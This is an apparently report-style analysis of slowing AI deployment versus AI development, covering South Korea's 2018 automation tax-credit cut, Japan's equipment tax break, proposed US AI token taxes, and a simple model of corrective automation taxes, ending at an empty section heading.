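# Slowing the spread of AI through the labor market versus slowing AI development

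## Deployment, development and the policies that slow each

Governments that want artificial intelligence to change society more slowly can slow the use of existing AI systems or the development of more capable ones. A deployment brake is a policy that slows use, such as a tax on the use of AI models or a law that reserves a job for humans. A capability brake is a policy that slows development, such as a legal cap on the training of new models.

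In economics, diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, occupations and households after its invention. Displacement is the loss of work by people whose tasks machines take over. Displacement tends to follow diffusion, but not always, since an office can adopt a machine and keep all its staff.

### From the chip to the claims office

An insurance company that wants a language model to read its claims depends first on specialized chips, which cloud companies install by the thousand in data centers. US export controls apply at this stage, restricting which foreign buyers can get the most powerful chips.

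A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic then uses computing power for research. This research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), and training runs, in which software adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Models among the most capable of their time are called frontier models. Proposals to pause or cap training apply to this research stage.

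Once the model is trained, the developer can sell inference, which is running the model to produce answers or actions. The insurer sends a claim file to the developer's servers, where software splits the text into tokens, units of a few letters each. The developer bills for every token the model reads or writes. A proposed US token tax would add to that bill. A regulator can also cut off the service, as Italy's did with ChatGPT in 2023.

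The insurer still has to deploy the model, which means connecting it to company records, rewriting procedures and deciding which payments a person must approve. Several policies affect this step. South Korea reduced tax relief for firms' spending on automation in 2018, New York regulates its state agencies' use of AI, and Illinois bans AI from doing the work of a therapist.

The last step is staffing, where the insurer may dismiss claims handlers, move them to other work, or leave posts empty as people quit. China's limits on dismissing workers whom AI replaces apply only to the first option. France's 35-hour week changes how many hours each employee works but does not restrict the technology.

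A policy aimed at one step can also affect others. Export controls can limit both training and inference because both use the same chips. A training pause, however, would let the insurer keep automating for years with models it can already buy.

### Why the two brakes answer different worries

Job loss depends mainly on how widely firms use AI. A model that could process every insurance claim in the country would displace no one until insurers installed it. Most employers are still at an early stage of adoption. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that about 20 percent of US firms use AI on the Census Bureau's conservative measure, and that most of them use it narrowly. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026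 in which US workers reported using generative AI for between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working time.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) attributes firms' slow adoption of AI mostly to the organizational friction that also slowed earlier technologies, rather than to labor law or the price of the tools. Electric power took decades to spread, and personal computers required new software, retraining and reorganized offices before the gains appeared in the statistics. A policy that slows deployment would add to this friction, and the case for it rests on the pace of change. SIEPR observes that a transformation lasting twenty years would give workers and governments time to adapt that one lasting three years would not.

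The risks of loss of control and catastrophic misuse depend mainly on what the most capable AI systems can do, and little on how many businesses subscribe to them. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it. Catastrophic misuse means that a person or group uses AI for something like building a biological weapon or attacking essential infrastructure. One copy of a system may be enough for either, even before it goes on sale, because developers run new models on their own machines before releasing them.

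Brookings uses "brakes" more narrowly than this report does, to mean measures that slow the automation of labor without necessarily discouraging the adoption of AI. It recommends them partly because they gain time "without undermining technology development itself". This appeals to people worried about jobs, but people worried about loss of control would object that the development they consider dangerous continues as before.

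The division is rough. More capable models can take over more tasks, so policies that slow development would eventually protect some jobs. Wide use puts AI tools within reach of more would-be attackers. Customers' payments also help fund further research, so policies that slow deployment might indirectly slow development as well. After the cases, this report discusses whether they do and whether people working on AI safety could use the extra time, because these questions matter only if the policies slow anything at all.

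### How to tell whether a policy slowed anything

The cases are nine policies, some in force and some only proposed. For each, the questions are whether it slowed what it was meant to slow, by how much, and how people got around it or could if it became law. A tax on one kind of software may push firms toward another kind, and a ban in one country may send users to a foreign server. The size of the effect is usually the hardest to determine, because it requires a guess at what would have happened without the policy.

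Economists often make that guess with a method called difference-in-differences. It measures two groups, one that the policy or event affected and one that it did not, before and after, so it needs only four numbers. The four below come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, splits them into fifths, and tracks the employment of workers aged 22 to 25, set here to 100 at the start.

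| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The exposed group fell 11 points, from 100 to 89, while young workers in the other occupations gained 10 over the same months. The difference between the two changes is −11 minus 10, or −21 points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would show a loss of only 11. If the exposed group had kept pace with the others, it would have reached 110, and 89 is 19 percent below that, which is the figure the paper reports. The same arithmetic can be used to study a policy, with firms that lost a tax credit in place of the exposed occupations, or the date of a new law in place of the release of ChatGPT.

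The comparison is valid only if more and less exposed occupations would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, which is doubtful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and that the gap shrinks when they control for education. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and SIEPR reports that two studies date the fall in hiring in exposed occupations to that earlier shock. With further controls, Brynjolfsson's team found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024.

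If people who cannot find work in exposed occupations take jobs in the comparison group, employment falls in the first group and rises in the second, so the method counts them twice. Meng and Chen list this as one of the ways the measured gap can overstate the loss. They also note that similar relative declines among young workers appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when language models could not have been the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

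### AI and jobs in late 2026

The most quoted figure on AI and job loss comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies the cuts US employers announce each month. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January through November 2026, or 21 percent of the total (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*), up from 54,694 a year earlier. Total announced cuts fell 41 percent over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI's share therefore rose from just under 5 percent to 21 percent partly because employers announced fewer other cuts, above all in government, where cuts fell by 92 percent.

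The figure is based on what employers said, and employers have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic looks better to investors if it blames new technology. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged "some AI washing" of layoffs that companies would have made anyway, alongside some real displacement. Other firms cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, or because of what they expect AI to do. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* describes a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60 percent had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies, while only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

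Since 2025, New York has asked employers filing the legally required notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. No employer ticked it for AI in the first year. National Law Review leaves open whether AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in the state or employers were not reporting it. California may provide better records, since a law signed in September 2026 will require notice of AI-related mass layoffs from July 2027.

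Studies that rely on data rather than employers' explanations mostly find little effect on overall employment. In the ADP data, employment across all ages grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. SIEPR found that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. An October 2026 analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' reported chatbot use to government records and found effects on earnings and hours very close to zero, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

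AI has not clearly raised unemployment even among new graduates, the group people worry about most. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used difference-in-differences to compare the unemployment of graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with that of older graduates and of young people without degrees. They found no significant relative rise, even after counting people who wanted a job but had not been searching. Because they grouped all recent graduates together, their average could hide job losses confined to occupations exposed to AI.

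Meng and Chen's evidence suggests that these results are less reassuring than they look. Workers report that AI saves them between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their hours, or roughly 36 minutes for every 100 minutes they spend using it. If every saved minute turned into lost employment, the response on Meng and Chen's scale would be 0.36. When they re-estimated the Yale comparison, assuming that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure, they could rule out only responses above 0.39. A finding of "no clear effect" is therefore compatible with firms having turned all the time saved into fewer jobs. At mid-2026 levels of use, however, this extreme case would mean a loss of around 2 percent of employment, far from the collapse that some forecasts describe.

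The studies that do find an effect find it in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the young workers' shortfall mainly to reduced hiring, concentrated in occupations where AI does people's tasks rather than helping with them. The gap grew from 15 percent in data through July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations because people there take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. That conflicts with SIEPR's unemployment figures, and researchers have yet to agree on how to measure exposure. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco 2026) finds the link only among the young and infers a slight effect on total unemployment.

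*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that gives a larger number. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend, and attributes the gap to people whom firms never hired. The researchers say interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. This is weaker evidence than the payroll study because a trend line has no comparison group.

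If jobs are lost mainly through reduced hiring, layoff counts will leave out most of the loss. A law against dismissals won't prevent most of it either, because it protects claims handlers who already have jobs but doesn't help the graduates who would have been hired next.

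## South Korea's cut in tax relief for automation, 2018

In the summer of 2017 the South Korean government announced that it would reduce a tax credit for firms that buy automation equipment. The press called this a "robot tax", but Yoon noted in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (2017) that it did not tax robots directly and that no country had adopted a tax that did. The cut took effect in 2018 for medium-sized and large firms but not for small ones, so economists could compare the two groups.

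### The credit and who lost part of it

From 2002, Korean firms could claim a tax credit for new automation equipment. The credit let them subtract a share of the equipment's price from the corporate income tax they owed, whereas a deduction would only have reduced their taxable profit. Industrial robots were the best-known equipment covered, but the credit also applied to design computers, automatic warehouses and machines for etching silicon wafers.

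The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. The new government of Moon Jae-in proposed extending it for two years at lower rates for bigger firms. The government wanted to reduce inequality and help small firms compete with large ones, not to slow automation.

Published accounts disagree about the rates. The correct ones are in Braun (2026), *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, a dissertation with a chapter on the reform. The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion piece by the president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes robot taxes, gives the same rates, but ITIF itself describes a cut from 7 to 3 percent for large firms. The last three columns below apply Braun's rates to a robot costing $100,000.

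| Firm size | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 | Net price in 2017 | Net price from 2018 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | $93,000 | $93,000 | none |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | $95,000 | $97,000 | 2.1% |
| Large | 3% | 1% | $97,000 | $99,000 | 2.1% |

The average Korean-made robot cost about $22,000, so the typical buyer lost $440. Firms also deduct a machine's cost from their taxable profit over several years, which lowers its net cost and makes the lost credit a larger share of that cost. Under Braun's assumptions about tax rates and depreciation, the cut raised the net cost by about 2.6 percent.

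Losing a $2,000 credit has the same effect on a firm's decision to buy a robot as a $2,000 tax, which is why economists call the reform a quasi-robot tax. After 2018, the government still subsidized every robot that qualified, but less generously.

A conglomerate could not keep the 7 percent credit by buying its robots through a small subsidiary, because the law counted a firm as small only if it was independent of any large business group and had limited sales and assets. Firms could still buy before the cut took effect, since they had several months' notice.

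### Whether tax systems favor machines

Supporters of a robot tax argue that the tax system already pushes firms toward machines. Bill Gates argued in 2017 that because a worker who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays income tax, a robot that does the same work should be taxed at a similar level. Braun also attributes part of the appeal of robots to this difference in tax treatment. A tax credit for buying robots widens the difference.

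The comparison leaves out some of the taxes on machines. An employer can deduct wages at once but usually has to spread the cost of a machine over years, and corporate tax applies to any profit the machine earns. If governments think owners of capital pay too little, they can tax profits or shareholders without deciding what counts as a robot. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's argument "profoundly misguided".

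Some evidence suggests that automation erodes tax revenue. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) finds that total tax revenue tended to fall as robots spread, most strongly before 2007, and that over the whole period taxation shifted from labor toward goods. That gives governments a reason to seek other revenue, but not necessarily to tax robots. Theorists have worked out conditions under which an automation tax would raise welfare, but they had almost no data on how firms respond to one, so the Korean reform attracted attention.

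### Fewer robots and less investment

The main evaluation is *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), and Braun's dissertation contains a later version. The team used two kinds of data because no source records which Korean firms bought robots. The International Federation of Robotics counts new robots by country and industry, and the Orbis database holds the accounts of individual firms.

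The team first used the robot counts to compare Korean industries with one another. Installations fell more in industries where more firms had lost part of the credit. Relative to the least affected 40 percent of industries, the most affected 40 percent installed about 76 percent fewer robots after the reform than the earlier pattern would predict.

The better-known result compares Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, which has similar income and also uses many robots. Installations in the two countries had moved in parallel from 2014 to 2017. From 2018 to 2021, Korean industries installed 30.2 percent fewer robots relative to their Japanese counterparts, according to the results section of Braun's chapter. The chapter's introduction gives 28 percent, but the 30.2 percent figure matches the underlying estimate. The margin of error is wide, with a 95 percent range of about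 3 to 50 percent based on the standard error. A second statistical method gave a fall of 547 robots per industry per year, which was not statistically significant.

For the firm data, the team matched affected firms with unaffected ones of similar size, age, industry and past investment. This was possible because many affected firms were small but belonged to a large group. The team measured investment as the yearly change in a firm's fixed assets, plus depreciation, as a share of its total assets. It fell by about 3 percentage points at affected firms relative to the others. The fall was in physical assets, with no significant change in intangible ones such as software.

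### Who hired more workers

Holtmann and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 paper that affected firms increased employment. In its summary of the paper, ITIF reports that there was no significant average effect and that only financially unconstrained firms shifted toward hiring. Braun's full results support ITIF's reading. The team ranked firms by size and age, since larger and older firms can usually borrow more easily, and split them at the midpoint. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 percent level.

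| Change at affected firms relative to others | All firms | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, in points of total assets | −2.8* | +0.3 | −5.5* |
| Number of employees | +2.0% | +4.3%* | +1.9% |
| Total staff costs | −0.3% | +1.3% | −0.4% |
| Sales | +1.1% | +5.6%* | +1.3% |

The team argues that unconstrained firms had the money to change how they produced. When robots became more expensive, these firms bought other equipment and hired people, so their total investment held steady. Constrained firms faced the same price rise but also lost cash that they could not easily replace by borrowing, so they invested less. Because headcount at unconstrained firms rose by more than staff costs, Braun infers that they hired mostly lower-paid workers.

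Their sales and profits also grew, and the team concludes that the old credit had led them to buy robots that were not worth the money. This is possible, but a firm whose sales rise by 5.6 percent would normally need more staff, whatever had happened to the price of robots. The team tried to isolate the effect of investment on sales with an instrumental-variables test, which uses only the changes in investment that the reform caused. Among unconstrained firms, however, the reform had barely changed total investment, so there was almost no variation for the test to use.

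The evidence for a difference in hiring is also weaker than the significance asterisks suggest. The estimates for constrained and unconstrained firms differ by only 2.4 percentage points, well within statistical noise, so it is unclear whether unconstrained firms hired more. The evidence for a difference in investment is much stronger.

Kang, Lee and Quach (2024) studied the same reform with tax returns, relying mainly on the sales thresholds that separate small firms from larger ones. According to Braun's summary of their working paper, robot adoption fell, and among firms with sales of 50 to 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8 percent while earnings per worker declined. Two teams using different data found some additional hiring, but only in part of the economy and apparently at lower pay.

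### Too large an effect for so small a price change?

A 30 percent fall in response to a price rise of about 2 percent would mean that firms buy roughly 14 percent fewer robots for every 1 percent added to the price. Few products are that sensitive to price. The 3-point drop in firms' investment is just as striking. It is about half of the sample's average investment, which was about 6 percent of assets a year, even though the credit applied only to some equipment and, according to Kang and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of large firms used it.

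Braun answers that tax breaks for investment have had large effects elsewhere. Eichfelder and colleagues found that investment fell by 17 to 20 percent when a government abolished a rule letting firms deduct 40 percent of a machine's cost early. In Braun's example, such a rule is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, close to the $2,000 that Korean firms lost. The Korean estimate is therefore high but not unprecedented.

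Other events probably account for some of it. South Korea's electronics industry was in trouble in 2018, partly because of the trade dispute between the United States and China, which buys many Korean components. The International Federation of Robotics reported at the time that electronics and car makers, which together bought 82 percent of the country's robots, had reduced installations, and that major electronics companies planned to invest less. If Korean electronics suffered more than Japanese electronics, the difference would appear in the comparison with Japan as an effect of the tax change.

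The firm results are less vulnerable to this objection, because the estimate stayed the same when the team compared firms only with others in the same industry and year. That comparison removes the effect of any slump that hit a whole industry, but not of one that hit large business groups harder than independent firms. The government also reduced research credits for large firms and cut the credit for safety equipment by the same two percentage points. Firms may have been reacting to all these changes, or to further ones they expected, rather than to the cut in the automation credit alone.

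The timing raises further doubts. The number of robots installed in Korea began to fall in 2017, before the cut took effect. In 2018 it fell by only 5 percent, to 37,807, so a gap of around 30 percent must reflect either much lower installations in Korea in later years or rising installations in Japan. Investment at the firms dropped sharply in 2018 and partly recovered over the next two years, which is consistent with some firms having bought early to claim the old rate.

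Japan was also an imperfect comparison because its large firms lost a tax break in March 2017, nine months before the Korean cut. That would have reduced Japanese robot purchases too, so on this point the comparison probably understates the effect of Korea's cut.

The smaller credit probably reduced robot purchases, but the 28 percent figure is too uncertain to use for predicting the effect of another tax. The cut also did not stop the spread of robots. South Korea had 774 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2018 and 1,012 in 2023, according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026). Robots last for years, so even a large fall in purchases changes the total slowly. If installations in 2018 were 30 percent below what they would otherwise have been, the country installed about 16,000 fewer robots, or roughly 5 percent of the 300,000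 it had.

### Japan's opposite policy

In January 2014, Japan introduced a tax break to encourage investment in advanced equipment. Large firms could deduct the whole cost of a qualifying machine in the first year or take a tax credit of up to 5 percent. The terms became less generous in 2016, and the scheme closed in 2017. Smaller firms had tax relief throughout, so they were the comparison group.

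Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, surveyed Japanese manufacturers about the robots they bought between 2010 and 2021. About 1,700 of the 13,000 firms they approached replied. Firms bought more robots when they were eligible for tax relief. Employment did not fall at firms that adopted robots, and it rose over the following one to three years. Moving from no immediate deduction to a full one was associated with about 2 percent more employees and 5 percent more sales.

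This looks like the reverse of the Korean result, where robots became more expensive and some firms hired more people. Both can be true because a robot affects employment in two ways. It takes over tasks people did, and it lowers costs, which lets the firm sell more and hire for other work. Adachi and colleagues conclude that the second effect was stronger in Japan.

But their estimate of how much the robots themselves contributed is hard to believe. Read literally, it implies that a firm that adopted robots because of the tax break more than doubled its workforce and increased its sales eightfold. A more likely explanation is that the relief also covered other machinery and software, so firms expanded for reasons unrelated to robots. Growth at one firm can also come at the expense of its competitors, which a study of individual firms would miss.

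For Japan, research on whole industries and regions makes that last worry less serious. *Robots and employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that falling robot prices between 1978 and 2017 increased both the number of robots and employment. But Japan adopted robots unusually early and makes its own, so cheaper robots may have created work there that they would not have created elsewhere. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots lowered both employment and wages.

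Korean studies also disagree about how automation affects employment. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* reports that a paper in a Bank of Korea journal found that firms adopting robots reduced employment by about 2 percent, while those adopting AI increased it. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) found that both technologies increased employment, at first only in temporary jobs. A government that makes automation more expensive can therefore expect less of it, but cannot be confident of saving jobs.

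### From factory robots to rented software

The Korean reform reduced a tax credit for buying equipment. Firms buy robots outright and use them for years, and in the Japanese survey only 0.6 percent of robot adoptions were leases. An insurer that uses a language model to process claims usually buys no such equipment and can deduct its token bill as a running cost, so there is no purchase credit for a government to reduce.

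Cash constraints should also matter less for AI than for robots. Robots cost tens of thousands of dollars before they produce anything, which helps explain why young and small Korean firms reacted so strongly to the cut. A firm can start using a hosted model for a small monthly bill and stop when money is short. A tax on that bill would rise with use, whereas losing a tax credit costs the firm once, when it buys the machine.

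The Korean exemption for small firms would also work differently for AI. *Transforming the Future*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that AI adoption in Korea is higher among larger firms and among younger ones. A measure that spared small firms would still reach many of the heaviest users but would leave out young companies that build their business around AI from the start.

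The risk that activity moves abroad is greater for software. ITIF argues that slower automation eventually sends factory investment to countries where firms can raise productivity faster. Moving a factory takes years, while an office can start sending claims to a model on a foreign server for processing the same day. To slow the adoption of rented AI by raising its price, a government would have to tax its use, including the use of models that run abroad.

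## The proposed US tax on AI tokens, 2026

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, a bill to tax AI use. It would charge companies that develop or sell large AI models, and the money would fund public-service jobs. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record, shows that the bill went to two House committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

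Casar wants the tax to slow automation as well as raise money, though the bill's opening rates are low. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) calls slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because delaying layoffs would give workers more time to adapt.

### What the bill would tax

The tax would fall on firms that develop, sell access to or modify certain foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots), according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the tax would take effect a year after the bill became law. A firm would owe either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including some transactions with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax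 AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less.

If a company sells all its tokens at market price, their value equals its revenue, so the 3 percent charge is larger. The token charge exceeds it only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what customers pay for them. The following examples use three invented companies, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

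| Company | Token value | AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells tokens at market price | 100 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sells flat-price subscriptions to heavy users | 200 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives its chatbot away | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The token charge matters mainly for AI that companies give away or sell cheaply. In those cases, the tax authority would have to estimate a market price, presumably from what similar models cost elsewhere.

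Open-weight models need a separate rule. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a firm with suitable hardware can run one without buying anything from an AI company. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company that deployed such a model to reduce workforce costs would pay the tax itself.

That rule depends on what the model is used for, which is much harder to establish than a sale. An insurer that rents a model would bear the tax, through higher prices, whether the model helped its claims handlers or replaced them. An insurer that runs an open-weight model would owe tax only if the model replaced them. If it installed the model to help its staff and then left posts empty as people quit, the tax authority would have to show that the model was the reason. Many cases would look like this, since AI seems to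 affect hiring more than dismissals.

### A rate that rises with unemployment

Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. Casar's model is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for poor households through a fee on telephone companies. Regulators adjust that fee every quarter to raise the amount the fund needs.

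In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that the tax would rise if AI began to cause significant job loss. But the formula does not account for why people are out of work. A recession caused by high interest rates would also raise the tax, increasing business costs at a bad time. A graduate who wanted to handle insurance claims but took a job serving coffee would not raise U-4, because she is employed. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but PRIA mentions no such power for ordinary recessions.

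Linking the tax to unemployment makes more sense as a way to fund the jobs program, which needs more money whenever more people are out of work, whatever the cause. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, named after the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. The new administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person, rather than a machine, would have to do the main duties. Up to a fifth of the money each year could pay for training.

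The program would be small at the opening rates. If taxable AI sales were $100 billion a year and each job cost $60,000 in pay and benefits, a 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion and pay for 50,000 jobs. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so one percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people. Hiring all of them would cost about $102 billion, more than the total taxable AI sales in this example. The bill would also give priority to permanent jobs, even though the tax rate would fall with unemployment and reduce the program's revenue.

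### Senator Kelly's alternative

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes the bill's three new taxes, which would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data that models generate), and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The money would go into a fund that starts with $30 billion from the Treasury and repays it over time. At Casar's opening rate, raising $30 billion in a year would take $1 trillion of AI sales.

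Only the tax on AI use would make it more expensive for an insurer to process another claim with AI. A tax on excess profits gives a company little reason to raise prices, because it takes part of what is left after costs. The advertising tax has almost nothing to do with automation. The Kelly bill is therefore mainly a way to raise money, and its supporters also present it that way. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, praises the bill because the industry would pay and workers would not bear the cost alone.

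The fund would pay for small-business programs and for routes into jobs that rely on human judgment or physical presence. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. Someone who lost a job to AI would get more help than under current law, but firms would automate at nearly the same pace as before. The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it, and Kelly's office had not said how much the taxes would raise.

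### Why firms might automate too much

Gates's argument for taxing robots like workers also applies to AI. US employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages and no equivalent tax on software. The labor-law blog OnLabor likens the price of a token to a wage for machine labor. Casar's 3 percent tax would close about two fifths of the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI use. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent tax on token charges. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief describes that rate as roughly what employers already pay in payroll taxes.

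*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper in economic theory, argues that automation can hurt the firms that automate. When an insurer automates a claims handler's job, it keeps the whole saving. The handler then has less to spend, but the lost sales are spread across many businesses, so the insurer bears only a small part of the loss. Every other firm faces the same choice, and together they automate more than they would if they could agree on a limit.

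In the model, each of N firms automates the following share of its work:

automation = (s − t − l/N) / k

Here s is what a firm saves on each unit of work it automates, t is the tax on that unit, and l is the spending that all N firms together lose because that unit is automated. A single firm bears only l/N of that loss. The term k sets how quickly automation becomes more expensive as a firm moves from easy tasks to hard ones. The firm keeps automating until the cost of automating the next task equals the gain.

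With s = 0.4, l = 0.3, N = 10, k = 1 and no tax, each firm counts only 0.03 of the lost spending and automates 0.37 of its work. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full 0.3 and automate only 0.10. A tax of 0.27 brings each firm down to that level, because 0.4 − 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.10. In general, the right tax is l(1 − 1/N), the part of the loss that falls on other firms. This is a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an action does to others.

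Without the tax, the firms earn less than they would if none had automated. When all ten automate 0.37, each firm's profit changes by (0.4 − 0.3) × 0.37 − 0.37²/2, or about −0.03. At 0.10, each firm gains 0.005, provided the government returns the tax revenue to them. Neither figure counts the workers' losses, which would be a further reason to limit automation.

The result depends almost entirely on l. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and varies the lost spending.

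| Spending lost per automated unit (l) | Automation without a tax | Automation best for the firms together | Corrective tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.09 (a subsidy) |

At present, l is probably well below 0.3. Most people who lose a job eventually find another, and many draw benefits in the meantime. The money an insurer saves goes to shareholders, who spend some of it, or to customers through lower premiums. The formula also counts each lost dollar of sales as a lost dollar of profit, although a firm that sells less usually has lower costs. If automation cuts prices enough to raise total spending, l turns negative and the model implies a subsidy. AI has not clearly raised unemployment so far, which also suggests that l is small, but l could grow if firms began to displace people faster than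 other employers could hire them.

Benefits reduce l as well. If Kelly's bill replaced three quarters of a displaced worker's wage, l would fall from 0.3 to about 0.075 while the payments lasted, and the corrective tax would fall from 0.27 to about 0.07. These figures ignore the spending that the taxes funding the benefits would discourage. Casar's jobs program would also reduce l by giving displaced people a wage to spend.

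Even with l at 0.3, Casar's opening rate of 3 percent is far below the tax implied by the model. If the wage for a unit of work is 1 and automating it saves 0.4, the AI costs 0.6, so Casar's tax would be 0.018 and would reduce automation from 0.37 to about 0.35. The model's tax of 0.27 would be 45 percent of the AI's cost, or fifteen times Casar's rate.

### How long a tax should last

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with a wide enough choice of other taxes should not tax the inputs firms use in production. Taxing inputs makes the economy produce less from the same resources, and the government can redistribute better by taxing income and consumption. Robots and AI tokens are both inputs. An exception arises when the government has no good way to compensate the workers a technology harms, because it can see what people earn but cannot set a separate income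 tax for each occupation.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles studied this exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, older workers in routine jobs have already chosen their occupation and cannot move to work that robots do not do. A robot tax keeps up demand for their labor, which helps them in a way that an income tax cannot. Young people can still choose another occupation, so fewer workers need the protection as the older generation retires, and the best tax on robots falls to zero.

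Applied to AI, this argument supports a temporary tax to protect workers such as a 55-year-old claims handler, and little or no tax once most workers have chosen their careers knowing what AI can do. Casar's rate depends on unemployment, so it could stay high long after the people who could not adapt had retired. The argument also assumes that young people can find other work. They could take office jobs when robots replaced manual workers, but AI can do much of that office work, and a student today cannot easily tell which occupations will be safe in twenty years.

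In 2026, theorists extended this line of work to AI and found that taxing it becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers, such as claims handlers and programmers, start to consider manual jobs. The likely reason is that before that point an AI tax mostly protects the pay of people who earn more than manual workers, while after it the tax also keeps those people from crowding into manual jobs and pushing down wages there. By this reasoning, a government should watch the movement of cognitive workers into manual jobs, which U-4 does not measure.

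### The case against a tax on AI

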